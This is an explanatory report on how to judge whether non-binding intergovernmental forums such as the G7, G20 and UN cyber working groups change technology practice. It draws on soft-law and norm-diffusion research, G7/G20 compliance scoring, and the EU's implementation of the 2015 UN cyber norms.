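# The Track Record of Non-Binding Intergovernmental Forums in Changing Technology Practice

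## What non-binding forums are and how to tell whether they change practice

A non-binding intergovernmental forum is a recurring meeting or process that governments convene and that can recommend action but cannot oblige anyone to take it. Examples are the Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20), where the leaders of large economies meet every year. Others are the United Nations working groups on cyber security, the Internet Governance Forum, and the series of summits on artificial intelligence that began in Britain in 2023. The governments agree on a text setting out what states or companies should do, such as not attacking one another's power grids or testing an AI model before releasing it, but nobody can go to court over a breach. It is hard to tell whether such texts change what states and companies do, or only what they say, because a government that signs a pledge and then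 acts on it might have acted anyway.

### Soft law and the bodies that produce it

The texts that forums produce are soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding. States make these commitments to each other, or companies make them at states' invitation. Soft law includes communiqués, declarations, codes of conduct and lists of norms (shared expectations about how a given kind of actor should behave).

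Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's scheme, which rates an agreement on three scales: obligation (whether it binds), precision (how much room the wording leaves) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it). Hard law scores high on all three. An agreement becomes soft as soon as it weakens on any one of them, so a binding treaty with very vague wording would count as soft. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, stay closer to ordinary usage and reserve the term for non-binding rules and promises that still shape expectations about conduct. Their definition suits forums better, since none of the texts forums produce are binding. Precision still matters among non-binding pledges, because outsiders have a fair chance of noticing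 a broken pledge to publish test results within ninety days, but not a broken pledge to behave responsibly.

States set up a treaty body through a treaty that they ratify at home, and it usually has a permanent secretariat. The World Trade Organization, whose panels rule on disputes between members, is close to a pure example. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as three or more states that send high-level representatives to recurrent meetings, on the basis of explicitly shared expectations, with no treaty and no secretariat. One of its examples is the Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 states follow common guidelines on the export of missile technology. The category of forum used here is somewhat wider. It includes the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries with a founding treaty and a large staff,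 and UN working groups, which borrow staff from the UN. An OECD recommendation or a working group's report binds nobody, and that matters more to the question of influence than how the host organisation was founded.

Standards bodies can change practice without any promise from governments. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, engineers maintain the protocols that computers use to exchange data, and manufacturers follow them because equipment that departs from them may not work with everyone else's. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024) describes how such technical standards become rules in practice and extends the point to insurance. Underwriters in the Lloyd's market have written clauses that define state-backed cyber operations and exclude them from cover. A company that ignores such a clause may lose money, which rarely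 happens when a company ignores a communiqué. A practice can therefore spread through markets while diplomats are discussing it, and the diplomats may then get the credit.

### Why governments choose informality

*The new terrain of global governance* finds that organisations that states founded with non-binding instruments make up one third of all international organisations in operation. Vabulas and Snidal, who use a stricter definition, found 149 such bodies since 1815, most of them from the past forty years. They also found that 32% of the informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of the treaty-based ones. Governments apparently prefer flexibility to binding rules where the stakes are highest.

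Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gives the classic list of reasons governments use informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible national pledge, to escape the political obstacles of ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to keep the option of changing or renouncing the deal. Even meetings can be kept secret. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, mention a conference call that G20 states held during the market falls of August 2011 without announcing it or publishing an agenda or minutes. Informality also makes negotiation easier, because delegations do not have to argue over every clause as they would if a court might later interpret it. Shaffer and Pollack report that, for the same reason, defenders of soft law think states will promise more in a soft text than in a hard one.

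Guzman and Meyer add two less obvious arguments. First, a state that breaks a binding commitment loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and unlike contract damages, these losses do not compensate the injured side. Hard law deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more harmful to the parties taken together, so states may rationally prefer soft law when they expect some breaches whatever they sign. Second, soft law has some value when nobody knows whether today's rule will still make sense in five years, which is true of many rules in technology policy. It lets a state depart from the rule and so push the others towards a better one.

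In cyber security the motives were also strategic. According to Sukumar and colleagues, the United States saw itself as the superior force and did not want binding rules to limit its operations, while Russia and China wanted a treaty mainly to constrain the United States and its allies. Both camps could accept a non-binding UN process. Companies also pushed for one at first, because they own much of the infrastructure and could put proposals to an informal process more easily than to a closed treaty negotiation.

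Governments that choose a non-binding forum give up force. Guzman and Meyer hold that hard law has a greater "compliance pull", meaning that states have stronger reasons to keep to it. Governments also lose a way to show that they are serious. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, points out that a state normally proves its good faith by accepting burdens such as a long negotiation and a ratification fight, which informality exists to avoid. A partner that intends to cheat can then sign as easily as one that does not. Vabulas and Snidal, in their earlier paper, add that members can leave easily, no public debate builds support at home or holds ministers to account, and no independent body monitors them.

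Soft commitments can still have value. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not. Yet each side observed the treaty's limits for several years on condition that the other did too, as Guzman and Meyer recount. Compliance was disputed, and Lipson cites documents in which Reagan accused the Soviets of violations. But each side could watch the other's weapons and respond in kind, and few technology pledges allow both.

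The survival of informal bodies should not count as evidence of influence either, because a meeting that costs little and binds nobody is easy to continue. Only 13% of those in the 2020 dataset had disbanded without a replacement, against 34% of treaty-based organisations in a separate count, though the informal bodies are younger on average and have had less time to disband.

### Four levels of change

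A forum may have effects at four levels: words, rules and institutions, conduct, and outcomes in the world. Suppose a government has always treated missile exports as a purely national matter. If it now endorses common export guidelines, its words have changed. If it adds rocket motors to its list of controlled goods and hires officials to examine licence applications, its rules and institutions have changed. If those officials refuse a sale they would once have approved, its conduct has changed. If fewer countries end up able to build long-range missiles, outcomes have changed. For a company, the four levels would be a public pledge, an internal policy, what its engineers do before a release, and whether harm follows.

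The political scientist Oran Young uses a similar scheme for environmental agreements. Young (2011) distinguishes outputs, which are the regulations and infrastructure that move an agreement from paper to practice, from "outcomes", which are changes in the behaviour of the relevant actors, and from progress on the problem itself. Young's "outcomes" correspond to conduct in the four-level scheme. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the officials may approve every application, or the buyer may turn to a supplier outside the group.

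The levels also differ in how easily they can be observed. Words are public by design, and laws and budgets are mostly public. Conduct is harder to observe, especially in cyber security, where intelligence agencies carry out many of the relevant operations and diplomats traditionally ignore them. Evaluators are often tempted to measure a forum by its texts and the agencies its members set up, because these can be counted.

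### Why change after a pledge is not yet a forum effect

The forum effect is the part of an observed change that would not have happened without the forum. It differs from compliance, which Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, define as a match between a rule and behaviour, whatever the reason. They distinguish compliance from effectiveness, which means that the rule led to the behaviour. If governments promise to go on doing what all of them already do, compliance will be perfect and the forum effect zero. A forum may also have accomplished a great deal even though every government is in breach, because they promised something difficult and got halfway.

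States often sign agreements to do what they already do, because negotiators need a text that everyone can accept and existing practice is the easiest place to find one. Sukumar and colleagues expect this where companies set the working rules. States would struggle to harmonise the policies of multinational firms, so they are more likely to encourage measures that match existing corporate policies than to impose new ones. A survey taken after the signing would then show that the practice was common to all the signatories, but not that it predated the agreement.

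A third factor may also cause both the signing and the change. The UN talks on cyber norms matured around the time of large cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia. A government alarmed by those attacks had reason both to send a capable diplomat to New York and to build a national response team. The two decisions would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

A ministry that has to report progress on a pledge can usually find a programme that resembles the pledge, relabel it and list it. States themselves supply much of the information about their performance, and *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) describes such self-reporting as often unreliable. Companies that report on their own pledges have the same incentive to relabel.

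Neither an improving trend nor a worsening one is enough to prove whether a forum worked. Sukumar and colleagues observe that cyber operations seem to have become more severe and sophisticated over the years, and that this calls the effectiveness of the negotiations into question. It does, but the operations might have worsened faster without the norms.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, forty states sign a pledge to adopt a security practice and forty others do not. Surveyors count how many states in each group follow the practice just before the pledge and again five years later.

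| Invented example | Before the pledge | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Non-signatories | 25% | 50% | +25 points |

The host of the forum will be tempted to announce that adoption among signatories has doubled. But the practice was spreading among non-signatories as well, by 25 points. If signatories would have moved at the same pace without the pledge, they would have reached 55%, and the forum effect is the remainder:

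(60 − 30) − (50 − 25) = 5 percentage points.

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in attacks. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) compares actual policy both with what would have happened without the agreement and with the best collective result. In its simplest form, the score is the improvement the agreement produced divided by the largest improvement possible. If the best result here is adoption by all forty signatories, the pledge scores (60 − 55) / (100 − 55), or about 0.11.

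Even the 5 points could be wrong, for several reasons.

The signatories may already have been adopting the practice faster before anyone signed, as their starting lead of 30% to 25% suggests. If that lead would have grown by another 5 points anyway, the forum had no effect. Something else may also have affected mainly one group, such as a regional law that covers most signatories and few of the others.

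Spillover instead makes the estimate too low, because non-signatories can also read the pledge and some may have copied it. Suppose copying accounts for 10 of their 25 points. Without the forum, the practice would then have spread by only 15 points, and the true effect on signatories is 15 points, three times the estimate. The more widely non-signatories copy a pledge, the more this comparison understates the forum's effect.

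The numbers are also small. Five percentage points of forty states is two states, so the effect would disappear if two signatories had merely renamed an old programme or would have adopted the practice by chance.

Finally, the answer depends on the measure used. Adoption doubled in both groups, so comparing growth rates shows no forum effect. But among states that lacked the practice at the start, 43% of signatories adopted it, compared with 33% of non-signatories, so the forum appears to have been fairly effective. The right comparison depends on how the practice would have spread without the forum, which the table doesn't show.

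### What would count as good evidence

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A forum cannot have caused a change that began before it took up the subject, while a sharp change soon after its text appeared at least suggests influence. The date when officials started drafting a law matters as well as the date it passed, since a law passed six months after a summit was probably in preparation before it. Negotiations that last for years make timing harder to interpret, because a government may act early to prepare for a text it expects.

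Comparing signatories with non-signatories is more informative the more alike the two groups were beforehand, so several years of earlier data are more useful than a large sample. When almost every state has signed, as happens with texts that the whole UN membership endorses, there may be no non-signatories to compare. Researchers can instead compare practices within the same state. If a government improved on the points the pledge covered but not on similar points outside it, a general rise in concern is a poor explanation for the improvement.

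Documents that cite the forum come closer to showing how the influence worked. A citation in a preamble is weak evidence, because a ministry may add it to lend weight to a decision it has already made. A cabinet paper or budget request that gives the pledge as the reason for spending money is stronger evidence. So is a law that reproduces an arbitrary detail of the forum's text, such as an odd definition or a particular number of days, that the drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently.

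The people who made a decision can explain what documents leave out, especially what they would have done without the pledge. How reliable their testimony is depends on who they are. Diplomats who spent years negotiating a text have a strong motive to believe it worked. An official who opposed the pledge and complains that it forced a change of plan is much more credible, as is a company engineer who can name the release it delayed.

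## What research on norm diffusion and compliance has found

Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm or policy from one state or company to others. Political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly through older cases such as women's suffrage, the laws of war and free trade, and have developed models of how a non-binding text could change conduct. Researchers who study treaty compliance are often more sceptical, and some doubt that even binding promises make states do much that they would not have done anyway.

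### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known model, which divides the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to behave differently. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then pressed armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, either an existing body such as the UN or one they found themselves, as Dunant helped to found the Red Cross. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, a cascade begins and others follow quickly, largely to maintain or improve their standing with other states and their own citizens. In the last stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, officials follow the norm out of habit and nobody debates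 it any more.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest, from cases such as women's suffrage and land mines, that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly, or "cascade", before a third of states have adopted it. According to the figures they use from Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Those twenty were about a third of the states that existed in 1930. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries that faced no such pressure. The campaign against land mines had the support of 60 states, also about a third, by May 1997, and that December 124 backed the Ottawa treaty banning the weapons.

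The threshold is a weak tool for prediction. Both norms succeeded, and a researcher looking back at a success can always find a point after which adoption sped up. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. They also call some states "critical" because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country that had none. If only a few countries produce a technology, a long list of signatories may not include any of the critical ones.

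Governments in the Americas set up the Inter-American Commission of Women in 1928, the first intergovernmental agency on women's issues, while other regions had nothing like it. Yet the norm of women's suffrage cascaded in similar ways in Latin America and elsewhere. Someone who had studied only Latin America might easily have credited the commission with a change that other regions went through without one.

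### Cyber norms as a process

Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, applied this research to cyber security and criticised diplomats for treating norms as products, negotiating over their wording as if agreement on it would produce the behaviour. They argued that a norm needs four ingredients: an identity (the group it applies to), a behaviour, a basis for regarding that behaviour as proper, and a collective expectation that members of the group will follow it. A UN report can name the group and describe the behaviour, but whether governments come to expect that behaviour of one another depends on what they do afterwards.

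Finnemore and Hollis also relaxed the life-cycle model. A norm can arise from habit, without an entrepreneur promoting it, as when people at a week-long meeting come to treat the seats they took on the first day as their own. In cyber security, operations that nobody challenges may therefore become normal. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that fear of setting such a precedent partly explains why the United States avoided discussing Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that press reports linked to Washington. They also allow for other scholars' view that norms develop in cycles rather than cascades, with disputes over an old norm producing a new one. Even an internalised norm keeps changing, because people have to interpret it each time they apply it to a new case.

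Promoters can spread a norm through incentives, persuasion or socialisation, which covers social pressures such as imitation, professional training and public shaming. The method affects how long the change lasts. A government that complies for a reward will probably stop when the reward does, unless its officials have made the practice routine by then. Different groups may also follow the same norm for different reasons. Software firms support the responsible disclosure of security flaws to protect their revenue, some researchers want the bounty, and states want to secure the systems they use. So wide adoption of a practice doesn't show that a forum's arguments persuaded anyone.

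Finnemore and Hollis think it is a mistake to dismiss the signatures of governments that don't intend to comply. They cite the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political agreement in which the Soviet Union made human rights commitments it did not mean. Activists used those commitments to press for change, and one of the groups they founded, Helsinki Watch, became Human Rights Watch. The example is a good reason not to judge a pledge after one year. But the same reasoning makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can say that any norm without effects is still at an early stage. Finnemore and Hollis do not, however, predict that a better process will produce effective norms, and they allow that failure may be the most common result.

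### Four ways a policy can spread

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) examines which states adopted free markets and democracy, and when, to find out why they did. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000, along the S-shaped curve typical of an innovation that spreads. The curve alone doesn't show that governments influenced one another, because each might have been responding separately to conditions at home or to the same outside shock, such as cheaper transport. The paper takes independent choice as its null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out first, and sets out four mechanisms by which one government's choice could affect another's. Each mechanism should produce a different pattern in the data.

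| Mechanism | Why a government follows | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state, or a body it influences, rewards adoption or punishes refusal | The promoter favoured the policy, and the adopters depend heavily on the promoter |
| Competition | A rival's new policy threatens to draw away investment or exports | Countries follow their closest economic rivals, and follow faster the closer the rivalry |
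| Learning | Experience abroad changes officials' beliefs about what works | Adoption rises after measurable success elsewhere |
| Emulation | Officials copy peers or experts because the policy has become the accepted thing to do | Adoption follows shared culture or membership of professional networks, whatever the results |

A single dataset can contain evidence of several diffusion mechanisms. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Simmons studied bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, which suggests competition. Countries that drew on loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also signed more often, so some of them may have acted under pressure. Signatures rose in years when the treaties were associated with larger inflows of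 investment, a sign of learning. Region, common language and colonial history made no difference, which counts against emulation.

Learning can also be selective. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that rich countries cut public employment when evidence suggested that cuts helped the economy, but largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors helped it. Ministries accepted the evidence that fitted economists' existing view that smaller government was the solution. A forum where officials exchange experience could spread a mistaken policy in the same way.

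Emulation is the mechanism most likely to change words without changing conduct. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Strang and Patricia Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Poorer governments may have been sincere but lacked the money.

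Any of the four mechanisms could work through a forum, since ministers at a summit can threaten, compare results or copy one another. They could also work without one, for example when a large market requires a security feature and exporters everywhere add it. To credit the forum, a researcher would have to show that states more involved in it adopted the policy sooner, after allowing for their trade, region and dependence on powerful states. Even then, cause and effect might be reversed. Simmons and colleagues mention the Latin American economists who trained at the University of Chicago and went home to liberalise their countries' economies. Their governments may have sent them there because they already wanted liberal reforms, and governments may likewise join forums that promote policies they already favour.

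### Shallow commitments

In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists reported that states mostly kept to international agreements, although hardly anyone enforced them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of this "managerial" school, held that most breaches came from ambiguous wording, weak administrative capacity or unforeseen social and economic change. They recommended consultation, technical help and more openness about what each state was doing. If they were right, a forum loses little by being unable to punish anyone.

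Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this may only mean the promises were easy to keep. States choose which agreements to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper's analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same small number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

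Compliance rates don't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The whaling treaties were shallow in this sense. Raustiala (2000) notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that for most of the treaties' history, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Evidence also later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

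Downs and colleagues then ask how much enforcement a deeper agreement would need. Suppose that keeping a trade agreement is worth *c* to a government in each period, compared with having no agreement, and that cheating would bring it a one-off extra gain of *d*. If the other side responds to cheating by suspending the agreement for *T* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

*d* ≤ *c* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

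where δ is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. With δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a suspension of two periods and 19 for a permanent one.

As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a stylised model where both sides start with tariffs of 100%, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds only if cheating would lead to a suspension of two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers would change with the model's assumptions, but they show why a modest agreement may survive without punishment while an ambitious one may fail. The model also assumes that each side can see when the other cheats, which is often untrue of cyber operations.

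Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, raises a similar doubt about environmental treaties. Negotiators usually set commitments first, put off enforcement and rely on soft measures. Victor thinks the evidence for this approach is misleading and does not carry over to global warming.

There are several possible replies. Punishment has drawbacks, and the Chayeses warned that retaliation over a minor breach could set off a long series of reprisals. They also expected openness to deter cheating without sanctions, because a government has less to gain from a violation it expects others to discover. And some agreements give states little reason to cheat. For instance, once states have settled on a common format for reporting computer intrusions, a state that departs from it mainly inconveniences itself.

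Depth is also hard to measure. Downs and colleagues propose using conditions at the time of signing, or the earlier trend, to estimate what would have happened without a treaty, and admit that either estimate is crude. A non-binding text could still be deep. Raustiala, in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that agreements differ in whether they are legally binding, how much they demand and whether anyone reviews performance.

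The main disagreement with the norm theorists is over what governments want. The tariff model holds *c* and *d* fixed, so governments comply only while it benefits them. If years of meetings, training and criticism lead officials to regard a practice as improper, they are less tempted to engage in it, and a deeper agreement becomes possible without more punishment. Such changes have happened, as the suffrage case suggests, but they took decades and depended on domestic campaigners.

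### Whether binding treaties achieve their aims

Binding treaties are the obvious benchmark for soft law. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties' effects and pooled the estimates from the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended.

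*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, says that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. Another finding from the synthesis is more encouraging for forums, which can offer socialisation but usually not enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary on sharing vaccines, cites Hoffman and colleagues' suggestion that the treaties that do work succeed more through socialisation and normative processes than through long-term legal mechanisms.

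The result is a useful but rough benchmark. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have evaluated only a small and probably unrepresentative share. Some individual treaties may also have worked well despite the average. Still, if ratified treaties on security and human rights have mostly failed to achieve their aims, it would be odd to assume from the start that a communiqué on similar subjects succeeds.

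Some researchers have tested non-binding instruments directly. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that four years later, most of the informed people questioned in four high-income countries knew of no significant change in policy or regulation resulting directly from the code. An earlier round of the research, eleven months after adoption, had found much the same. These answers address whether the code caused change, though the respondents could have missed indirect influence. To explain the result, the study draws on work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who hold that agreements of this kind need incentives that suit the participants, institutions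 that promote compliance, and well-resourced groups that press for action.

Environmental policy offers a more favourable case. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, judge agreements by whether they change behaviour in ways that help solve the problem. One of their cases, which they associate with "learning by doing", is a voluntary scheme for trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Under the scheme, importing governments received information about dangerous substances and could refuse shipments. This let officials test the procedure before states made it binding in the 1998 Rotterdam Convention. The treaty is a clear change in rules, but it does not establish whether fewer people were poisoned as a result.

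### How researchers score G7 and G20 pledges

The G7 and G20 have their own long-running compliance records. The G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, both based at the University of Toronto, select some of the commitments in each summit's documents and collect evidence of what every member did about them before the next summit. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The analysts average these scores and often convert the average *s* into a percentage:

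compliance = (*s* + 1) / 2 × 100.

The percentage is easy to misread because partial compliance also raises it. If four of the seven G7 countries comply fully with a pledge, two comply partly and one does nothing, the average is (4 + 0 − 1) / 7, or about 0.43, which converts to 71%, although only 57% of the countries complied fully. If all seven complied only partly, the score would still be 50%.

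These scores measure compliance, but they cannot be used to determine whether the forum caused it. A government earns the same +1 for continuing an old programme as for starting a new one, and non-members are not scored, so members cannot be compared with them. Analysts must also decide what counts as compliance, and vaguely worded commitments are easier to meet. Comparing average scores between summits does not reveal the forum's effect either, because leaders can raise the average by promising less.

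Digital and AI pledges are especially prone to these problems. If G7 leaders promised to "promote discussion of trustworthy AI", a member could comply by holding a workshop. Timing can also mislead, because a member may already be doing what it pledges to do. Suppose the leaders had pledged in 2023 to develop risk-based rules for AI. The European Union, which takes part in the G7, could then have been scored as fully compliant because its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the pledge.

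Scoring also requires an aim that somebody can check. Nobody can score a government on "human-centric AI", for example, without first deciding what would count as failure. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) examined 13 AI documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. They coded six by hand and used software to identify recurring topics in all 13. Eighteen concepts appeared in every one of the six, but the institutions often attach different values to the same terms, such as "trustworthy" or "human-centric" AI. They also found a persistent gap between high-level values and ways of putting them into practice, and they call for technical standards, benchmarks and methods of measurement to close it. Their study mapped themes and did not grade how easily an outsider could check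 each aim, so it is only indirect evidence about measurability.

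## The UN cyber norms: what governments built at home

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, meeting at the United Nations, agreed on eleven norms for the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Under the norms, states should build protections at home, such as for their power grids, and refrain from certain acts abroad, such as attacking other countries' power grids. Every UN member has since endorsed the norms, so there is no comparison group. Evidence of their influence has to come from the dates and wording of governments' decisions and the reasons governments gave for them.

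### From a treaty proposal to a permanent forum

Russia started the process in 1998 by proposing a binding agreement on cyber security. When other states did not accept it, Russia suggested a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group of states that studies a difficult subject and makes recommendations by consensus. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, the first GGE, in 2004, failed because of US opposition. A second agreed on a short programme of work in 2010, and a third expanded it in 2013. The fourth met from July 2014 to June 2015 and wrote the eleven norms. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on member states to be guided by it. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers the GGEs the most influential of the multilateral talks on the subject.

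The fifth GGE failed in 2017 because its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. Cuba publicly objected to language on self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then ran a sixth GGE alongside an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that all member states could join. In their 2021 reports, the OEWG reaffirmed the eleven norms and the GGE added guidance on how governments could put each one into practice.

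A second OEWG held eleven sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. In July 2025 the group agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, open to all 193 member states. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the meeting, describes two new working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on the basic capacities that states need to protect it. Delegates also argued over any state's right to block outside organisations from taking part.

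The talks avoided the hardest subjects from the start. According to RUSI's commentary, diplomats excluded espionage and discussed offensive operations only in general terms, because no major power would renounce them. These limits made agreement possible, but they also suggest that the norms are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that they require little that the main cyber powers would be reluctant to give.

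### What the norms ask for

In *A UN Effect?*, a study for the European think tank interface, Pawlak and Rupp (2026) classify eight of the norms as positive, meaning that states are expected to do something, and three as prohibitive, meaning that states are expected to refrain from something. Critical infrastructure means systems the public depends on, such as hospitals, banks and water supplies.

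| Norm | What a state should do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate with other states to make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices | Positive |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the culprit | Positive |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | Prohibitive |
| d | Consider how best to cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of ICTs | Positive |
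| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Positive |
| f | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or support others who do | Prohibitive |
| g | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Positive |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Positive |
| i | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain for ICT products and prevent the spread of malicious tools | Positive |
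| j | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | Positive |
| k | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for attacks | Prohibitive |

The table's division is approximate. Norm c is worded as a prohibition, but a government that wants to keep attackers off its territory has to detect and stop them, which takes money and staff. Some norms also require very little. A state can satisfy norm d by considering how to cooperate, and norm f covers only conduct that already breaches a state's legal obligations.

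### How the EU implements the norms

Pawlak and Rupp asked whether the norms serve as a global reference point that influences how states govern cyber security. They call this possible influence a "UN Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries. They studied the EU because it has unusually many cyber laws and policies, many of them from the decade after 2015.

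Pawlak and Rupp distinguish three mechanisms of implementation. In alignment, a state that helped write the norms writes its existing domestic practice into the international text. In adoption, a state takes over an agreed norm with little change. In adaptation, it tailors the norm to its own laws and institutions. Alignment isn't evidence that the forum changed domestic practice, because the practice came first and shaped the norm. Estonia, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, all EU members at the time, had experts in the 2015 group, so alignment is a serious possibility here. But Pawlak and Rupp classify their findings by norm and legal form, and don't say which mechanism produced each measure.

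They asked whether the EU had laws, policies, institutions or partnerships that served each norm's aim, counting only EU-level measures that were in force or published. They found 55 implementation activities, including some for every norm. Under norm g, for example, they list the NIS2 Directive, which makes organisations in 18 sectors manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. Under norm h, they list a reserve of private security firms that can help a government during a major attack. The EU has also opened this reserve to Moldova and Ukraine.

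They found that the EU had implemented the norms most robustly where it had passed laws that set out duties, named an authority to supervise them and provided for enforcement. Protection of critical infrastructure was among the strongest areas. The EU had made more progress on the positive norms than on the prohibitive ones, partly because national security remains the responsibility of its member states.

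The entries under the prohibitive norms show how hard restraint is to record. For norm f, the activities are designating critical sectors, stating a view on international law, developing a position on cyber defence, and setting up a cyber command with channels to its counterparts. A government could do all four while planning to attack foreign power stations. For norm k, Pawlak and Rupp acknowledge that no EU-wide rule prohibits attacks on other countries' response teams. Determining whether states held back would require evidence about their operations, which domestic laws do not provide.

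The finding most relevant to the norms' influence is that the EU implements them largely implicitly. Many EU measures match the norms' aims, but EU institutions rarely present these measures as contributions to the UN framework.

### Did the UN norms cause any of it?

Pawlak and Rupp reached the figure of 55 by including any measure that fits the aim of a norm, whether or not officials adopted it with the norm in mind. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to collect examples for diplomats to discuss, and they do not claim to assess the EU's compliance definitively. But because the test ignores motive, it cannot separate the forum's influence from the other reasons a rich region regulates technology. Pawlak and Rupp also note that such mapping can help the states that oppose Russia's demand for new rules, by countering the argument that the existing norms lack practical relevance.

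The dates of some prominent measures rule the 2015 norms out as a cause.

| EU measure | Norm it serves | Start | Could the 2015 norms have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Europe crisis exercises | g, h | First held in 2010 | No |
| Directive on attacks against information systems | c, d | Adopted in 2013 | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation | e | Proposed in 2012, adopted in 2016 | Not the proposal |
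| First NIS Directive, since replaced by NIS2 | b, g | Proposed in 2013, adopted in 2016 | Not the proposal |
| Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox | a, b | Adopted in 2017 | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | i, j | Proposed in 2022, adopted in 2024 | Yes |

The GGEs of 2010 and 2013 had already discussed norms before the 2015 report, and the EU has since revised and extended most of its early measures. The UN process could have influenced those revisions. However, the EU was also legislating heavily on digital matters that the norms barely touch, such as competition between online platforms, the removal of illegal content and the safety of AI systems. Its cyber laws look like part of that broader expansion of digital law.

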